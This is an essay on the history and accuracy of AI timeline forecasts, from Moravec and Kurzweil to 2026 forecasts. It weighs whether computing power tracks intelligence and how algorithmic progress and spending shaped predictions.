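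Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even faster rate for this kind of progress, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. But small models can learn from the outputs of large ones, so part of their efficiency depends on compute that others have already used on the large models.

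### Does better software need bigger computers?

The tripling that Alexander relies on comes from work at Epoch AI by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Even so, Ho's paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that added compute had mattered more than better algorithms.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those 22,000-fold gains by experiment. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and all of them together saved less than 90%.

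The large gains came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, which OpenAI and others have used since about 2018. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 1/29 to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 1/77 at the largest scale of 2017. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, even though neither design has changed.

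These experiments include an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one, two cases missing from Moravec's evidence from computer vision. The old program improves on a faster machine but falls further behind the new one, and the new program shows only a small part of its advantage on a slow machine. McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas, but researchers could not have got much out of them on the computers they had, as Moravec argued.

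The experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that there isn't yet enough data on real models to test in detail whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

Steven Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that the tripling is mostly an artefact. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, Epoch AI's method would have recorded algorithmic progress every year. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is also the rate Cotra assumed.

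As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the program to the chips, and 8 to better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes much of the progress to data, and notes that two companies that label data for AI developers each take in around $1 billion a year.

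Where today's models stand on Cotra's scale depends on the disputed rate of efficiency gains, because the scale counts FLOP used with the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is worth about 10^30 FLOP on that scale, which is well past the lifetime anchor but only a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor. If efficiency has grown 30% a year, the same run is worth about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, just short of the lifetime anchor.

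Some progress doesn't fit on this scale. Since September 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Training compute kept growing at about the same rate, so it can't explain the difference. On some benchmarks, reasoning was as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But reasoning models also use far more compute to produce each answer, so the new idea again came with more computation.

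### What remains of the hardware-pacing claim

Moravec's claim that AI keeps pace with its researchers' computing power has been a good approximation for the best language models since 2020. Compute explains most of the improvement at the frontier, and some of the rest came from advances that were useful only with enough compute. His reasoning about trial and error also looks sound. Companies now use much of their compute on experiments to learn which training methods work before they commit to a large run. In a comment that Alexander's 2022 post quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that new approaches generally appear once researchers have enough compute to tinker with them.

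Researchers' computing power did not track the price of computers. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a fixed budget buys about 11 times as much computation after six years, whereas fivefold annual growth in computation gives more than 15,000 times as much. During the big freeze, shrinking budgets for each machine cancelled out the fall in prices, and in the 2020s growing budgets multiplied its effect. Even with a perfect curve of price-performance, a forecaster would have overestimated researchers' computing power during the freeze and underestimated it in the 2020s.

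Spending on computing may also stop growing before chips stop improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest models of 2030 could have about 3,000 times as much training compute if the present trend continues. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. After three more years at that rate, it would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year.

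Progress might then have to come from better algorithms, and AI systems may do much of the work of finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would make progress independent of hardware. If the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, as the Transformer did, then even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough training compute to use them.

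## What equating computation with intelligence did to forecasts

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted the growth of supercomputers well, and Moravec's forecast for the $1,000 machine was also close. Predicting when programs would think like people is a different task, but defining human-level AI as computing power equal to the brain's obscures the difference. By that definition, human-level AI arrived in 2002, when a supercomputer passed Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, or in 2011, when one passed Kurzweil's 2005 figure, although nobody observed human-level AI in either year.

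These are some of the best-known dates for AI itself:

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What would arrive | When | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human equivalence | About 2028 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1997 | Humanlike robots | 2040 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI (the case for it) | By about 2033 | Open |
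| Yudkowsky | 1999 | A self-improving AI that surpasses people | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A pass in the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | 2025 most likely, 2028 on average | Open |

Yudkowsky made his forecast at 19. He includes it, with some embarrassment, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he attacks this whole way of predicting AI.

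### Which mistakes came from the equation?

One way to test whether equating computation with intelligence caused a forecasting mistake is to imagine a forecaster who agrees that AI needs a lot of computing power but denies that computing power is intelligence. If this forecaster would have made the same mistake, something else caused it.

Moravec's first dates were much too early. He later recalled that when he imagined his Apollo-scale project in 1974, he expected the growing computer to be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". He supposed the programs would arrive more or less with the hardware. Our imagined forecaster could have supposed this too, since it is a belief about how fast researchers find programs. Moravec's early estimate of the brain's computing power was also far below his later one.

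Moravec's dates later moved to 2028, then 2040, then about 2053. In 2009, according to Grace (2015), he wrote that computers were no longer getting cheaper so quickly and that closing the gap to 100 million MIPS would take another 20 or 30 years. A home computer then had about 10,000 MIPS, so the gap was a little over 13 doublings, and his estimate allows 18 to 27 months for each. He concluded that robots would surpass us "well before 2050". His estimate still includes no separate time for software.

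Equating computation with intelligence misled Moravec's readers more than Moravec himself. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts "strong AI" for 2010, but *Mind Children* gives that date only for hardware as powerful as a brain. It becomes a date for AI only if the reader assumes that such hardware would also be as intelligent as a brain.

Kurzweil's short, fixed delay for software can't come from equating computation with intelligence, because anyone who fully believed they were the same would allow no delay. He graphed the hardware trend and then added a decade by judgement, so the graph made his final date look better supported than it was. If he had allowed anything from 5 to 40 years for software, the same hardware date of 2020 would have put human-level AI between 2025 and 2060.

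People could equate computation with intelligence without expecting the wrong route, because the equation doesn't imply where the programs come from. They could have expected them from brain scans, robots or a library. But people who measure machines against lizards and brains will naturally look to lizards and brains for the programs as well. Moravec expected a profitable utility robot industry to build machines that matched increasingly intelligent animals, one after another, and Kurzweil expected scanners to reveal the brain's methods.

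The worst effect of equating computation with intelligence was false precision. If machines count as human-level once their computing power reaches a fixed threshold, a smooth growth curve gives a single year for their arrival. Without the equation, reaching that threshold is only one of several things that must happen. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 is the clearest example, since he based it on a billionfold increase in computation and not on anything machines would have to do.

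The date also requires computing to stay on its curve for years after machines match people. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why it should, since machines that think thousands of times faster than we do should design better chips much sooner. Kurzweil answered that this faster research is what will enable the trend to continue. That could be true if improvements become harder to find at the same rate as researchers become faster, but he gave no reason to expect this. If Kurzweil is right that machines will match people in 2029, his curve becomes less trustworthy for the 16 years that follow.

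### What the method was good for

Nothing that happened in McCarthy's lifetime or ours could have disproved his guess of 5 or perhaps 500 years. Moravec and Kurzweil published an estimate of the brain's computing power, a price for computing and a growth rate, so readers could change one of the numbers and get a new date. When a forecast failed, others could identify which input was wrong. In Epoch AI's data, price-performance grew more slowly than Kurzweil expected, while spending on AI grew much faster than he assumed.

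The method also gave dates in the 2020s and 2030s when, by Moravec's account, many AI researchers spoke of centuries. If AI matches people in 2030, Moravec's forecast of 2040 will have been off by 10 years, and a forecast of 2200 by 170. Those researchers were extrapolating from the slow progress of the past few decades. Moravec had traced that slowness to the big freeze in computing power, which was ending.

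Both benefits, the early dates and the checkable arithmetic, come from treating computing power as something AI needs. A forecaster could have had them without also claiming that computing power is intelligence.

### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom's 1998 paper on superintelligence shows how far Moravec's figure could carry somebody who mostly avoided the equation. Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as his low estimate for the brain. For the high one he counted signals:

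10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = about 10^17

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. He worked out when its successors would reach each figure, depending on how long computing power took to double:

| Operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | First supercomputer to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
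| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 | 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 | 2018 |

Both machines arrived within his range. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such computers. He also estimated that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns by about 2012, but called this "a wild guess".

Bostrom usually kept hardware and intelligence apart, but he came close to equating them when he wrote that computers in the 1970s had about the computing power of insects and had also reached approximately the intelligence of insects. He concluded from Moravec's history of the big freeze that the cause of AI's stagnation was known and had gone away. But although a lack of computing power may have been enough to stop AI in the 1970s, other obstacles could remain after computers became more powerful.

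Bostrom forecast the timing of hardware progress well but misjudged backpropagation, a method that traces a neural network's error backwards through its connections and adjusts each of them to reduce it. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly, so he mostly dismissed it and looked to the brain for something better. Today's language models, which have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, learn by backpropagation.

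He was more accurate about how much the designers would need to know. He described an experiment in which researchers redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. He took this as evidence that the cortex learns in a fairly general way, so engineers might need to copy only a few learning rules. The designers of language models copied even less, but one general design, the Transformer, now learns from text, images and sound.

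Bostrom added four postscripts over the next ten years. In 2005 he reported that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined only "the case for" superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50% likely.

### Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, took a different lesson from the same literature. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his forecast around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Two of Kurzweil's claims convinced him, that computing power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades and that the amount of data in the world would too. His own reasoning then went as follows:

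- The more computation and data there are, the more valuable an algorithm becomes that can use them, so researchers have a growing incentive to find one.
- Better algorithms make computation and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment in both.
- During the 2020s, it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.
- Big things would start to happen at about that point and would eventually lead to AGI.

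The argument uses Kurzweil's curves to predict what researchers will find worth doing, without estimating the brain's computing power. That prediction was mostly correct. GPT-3 was trained on far more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime.

In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, and a 90% chance of its arriving between 2018 and 2036. He thought that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because it makes the search for algorithms easier and lets researchers use less efficient ones.

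In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally able people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably not a representative group. Shulman's challenge was fair, because a range calculated from one person's beliefs can be as falsely precise as a single year.

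Legg made a nearer-term forecast at the end of 2011. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, but it was more than two years late and couldn't process sound.

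Legg has kept the same forecast date for a quarter of a century. In 2023 he told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In a later interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave the same odds for a "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would include inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, three to six years later, so readers who remember only "AGI by 2028" could easily expect these abilities too soon.

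### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's dialogue is the most thorough attack on forecasts based on the brain. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, which anyone can graph; how much they know about building minds, which is very hard to graph; and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing. The amount needed falls as knowledge grows, while the amount available rises. At some point the amount available must reach the amount needed, but a forecaster who can graph only the first can't tell when.

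Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computing power doesn't establish how much computation AGI will need. It shows only how much evolution needed, using methods unlike ours. He compares this with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that we fail to see that this comparison is equally useless only because we don't know the details.

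He is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip performs billions of steps one after another. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of others.

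Yudkowsky's comparison with energy is clever, but it seems to prove less than he wants. Computers in the 1950s already used thousands of watts, compared with the brain's 20, and more electricity wouldn't have improved their programs. Researchers did lack computing power, and Moravec could point to vision, reading and chess programs that improved as they got more of it. So computation is a much better quantity to plot than energy, even if the brain's total is a poor threshold for machine intelligence.

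The evidence about that line favours Yudkowsky. AI's abilities did not jump when supercomputers passed any of the estimates of the brain's computing power, or when training runs used more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues that evolution is so stupid that engineers with the same computing power shouldn't find it very hard to match its work. Yudkowsky replies that today's supercomputers should then do a better job of matching a spider's vision and agility. Similarly, robots with more computing power than Moravec's figure for a monkey still fail at nearly half their household chores.

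### Karnofsky and Alexander reply

Yudkowsky's main target was Cotra's report on biological anchors. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. The report calculates when somebody could afford to train a very large model by known methods. If that approach would work at all, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that date, either this way or more cheaply. Yudkowsky's claim that better methods will need less computation then doesn't count against the report, because better methods would only bring the date forward.

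This is a good defence of Cotra's numbers, but it makes them less informative. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, because other considerations pointed to later dates. If it is only a bound, a median of 2052 is compatible with AI arriving in 2028 and doesn't help much in choosing between the two dates. The defence also assumes that the known methods could work. Yudkowsky suspected that they couldn't, and that a model like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level, however large it was made. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, with more training compute and new training in how to reason.

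Karnofsky also thought Moravec deserved more respect. In his view, a 1988 prediction of AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressively close for a technology that nobody had a plan for, and much closer than the common intuition that AI was nowhere near. But Karnofsky accepted Yudkowsky's version of the date. Moravec actually gave 2028 for human equivalence, which would have made Karnofsky's case stronger.

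Alexander sympathised more with the attack. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts space travel for the year when ships grow as large as the moon. The scientist plots something easy to measure and overlooks the need to invent rockets. Alexander also offered the other side a reply. Building bigger ships gets no one nearer to space, but researchers with unlimited computation could rerun evolution until it produced intelligence. Every new idea in AI can therefore count as a way of doing the same job with less computation.

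One commenter he quotes, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 with enough computing power, which it obviously couldn't. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range within which more computation improves it, and that above this range the gains soon become very small. This explains why both sides can find good examples. Computing power predicts progress quite well within a method's range, but outside it the forecaster has to know whether somebody will find another method.

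Four years later, again on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Yudkowsky's new paradigm had not come and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. He considered the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 too small a change to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods worked quickly or because people found better ones, and Alexander thought this was basically right.

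Yudkowsky's other complaint is about Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Alexander checks it against Moravec, who "said 2010" in 1988, and Kurzweil, who "said 2023" in 2001, and gets 22 years for both, but these are their dates for hardware. Moravec's date for AI was 2028, which was 40 years away, and Kurzweil's was 2029, which was 28 years away.

Platt's Law is most damaging to forecasters who keep postponing their date. In 1997 Moravec predicted a humanlike robot in 43 years, and in 2003 he predicted one in about 50. Whatever the faults in his method, Kurzweil didn't postpone his date of 2029 as it got closer. It was 30 years away in 1999 and is 3 years away now.

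### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the dates he has predicted for later events. In 2010 he graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By that count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

Independent graders have given much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-step scale from true to false. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in how to judge such forecasts. Armstrong later had volunteers grade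 the book's predictions for 2019, and they rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and about half as plainly false.

Much of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Good dictation software existed by then, but nearly everyone still typed. A grader who asks whether the technology was available will score the prediction higher than one who asks whether people used it. Kurzweil graded his own predictions, so he could choose the more lenient test.

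The investor Nathan Benaich follows a stricter rule in the annual *State of AI Report*, where a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, not just the easiest (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). By this standard, the report lists 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among its own 10 predictions for the past year. Those predictions look only 12 months ahead, whereas Kurzweil's looked 10 or 20 years ahead, so one would expect Kurzweil's score to be lower.

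These scores are weak evidence about Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029. Most of the predictions concern things like portable computers and speech software, and being right about those doesn't make someone right about minds. The fall in his scores from 2009 to 2019 is more informative, because it shows that his predictions got worse the further ahead he looked. When he was wrong, he had usually predicted things too early.

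### 2029 among the forecasts of late 2026

In 1999 Kurzweil's date was far earlier than most experts'. It is now somewhere in the middle:

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Even chance by 2028 |
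| Demis Hassabis, August 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kurzweil | AI that passes the Turing test and matches any person at anything | 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that outdoes top experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

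In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports the view of Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) restates his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The forecasts are for different things, so the 23-year spread is partly a disagreement about words. An AI could replace every researcher at an AI company in 2027 and still be unable to fold laundry. The AI Futures Project would then be right, but full automation might not come until 2040.

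When Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Patel (2026) said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they differed mainly on how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median year for full automation is the same year Moravec gave in 1997 for humanlike robots, but he and Moravec reasoned so differently that neither forecast supports the other.

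The later dates deserve some suspicion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The LEAP panel consists of experts and superforecasters, who answered in April and May, about six months before the most recent forecasts in the table. Still, underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't show that the same people are wrong about the next 24 years.

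The AI Futures Project partly follows Moravec's approach. It forecasts when AI developers will have enough effective compute, but it doesn't derive the required amount from a brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set this threshold, using the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. They prefer the speed-up. Unlike the retina measurements Moravec relied on, all three measure what AI does, so forecasters can use them to correct the threshold as new results come in.

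In November the project brought its forecast forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecast relies heavily on a single uncertain estimate, much as Moravec's relied on the retina.

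### Credit for a nearly right date

Suppose that AI does match people at nearly everything in 2029. How impressed should we be with Kurzweil?

A year drawn at random from the 21st century would have had a 7% chance of falling within three years of the right one. If a sound method gets that close half the time, a hit multiplies the odds that the method was sound rather than lucky by about seven. That would be strong evidence if we had chosen Kurzweil in advance, but many people have published dates, and we remember the ones that look good now. The forecasts in the first table are so closely spaced that anything arriving between 2020 and 2040 would have been within four years of a published date.

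It also matters whether the steps of Kurzweil's argument came true. His errors about prices and spending shift the predicted date in opposite directions, and the software came mostly from learning from text rather than from copying the brain. If the date is right anyway, that is partly because his errors cancelled out, which nobody could have counted on in 1999. He still deserves credit for seeing that exponential growth in computing would matter more than most experts believed, and for standing by an unpopular date that could turn out to be wrong.

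Legg would deserve more credit, since his date and his reasons have both held up so far. Moravec was right that AI would take off once researchers had much more computing power, but AI did not advance through the stages in the order he predicted.

The reasons behind a forecast matter because people act on them long before they can check whether its date was right. An investor who believed Kurzweil's reasoning in 1999 would have invested in brain scanners, and one who believed Moravec's would have bought shares in robot companies. Legg's reasoning favored learning programs that improve with more data and computation, which would have been a much better investment.
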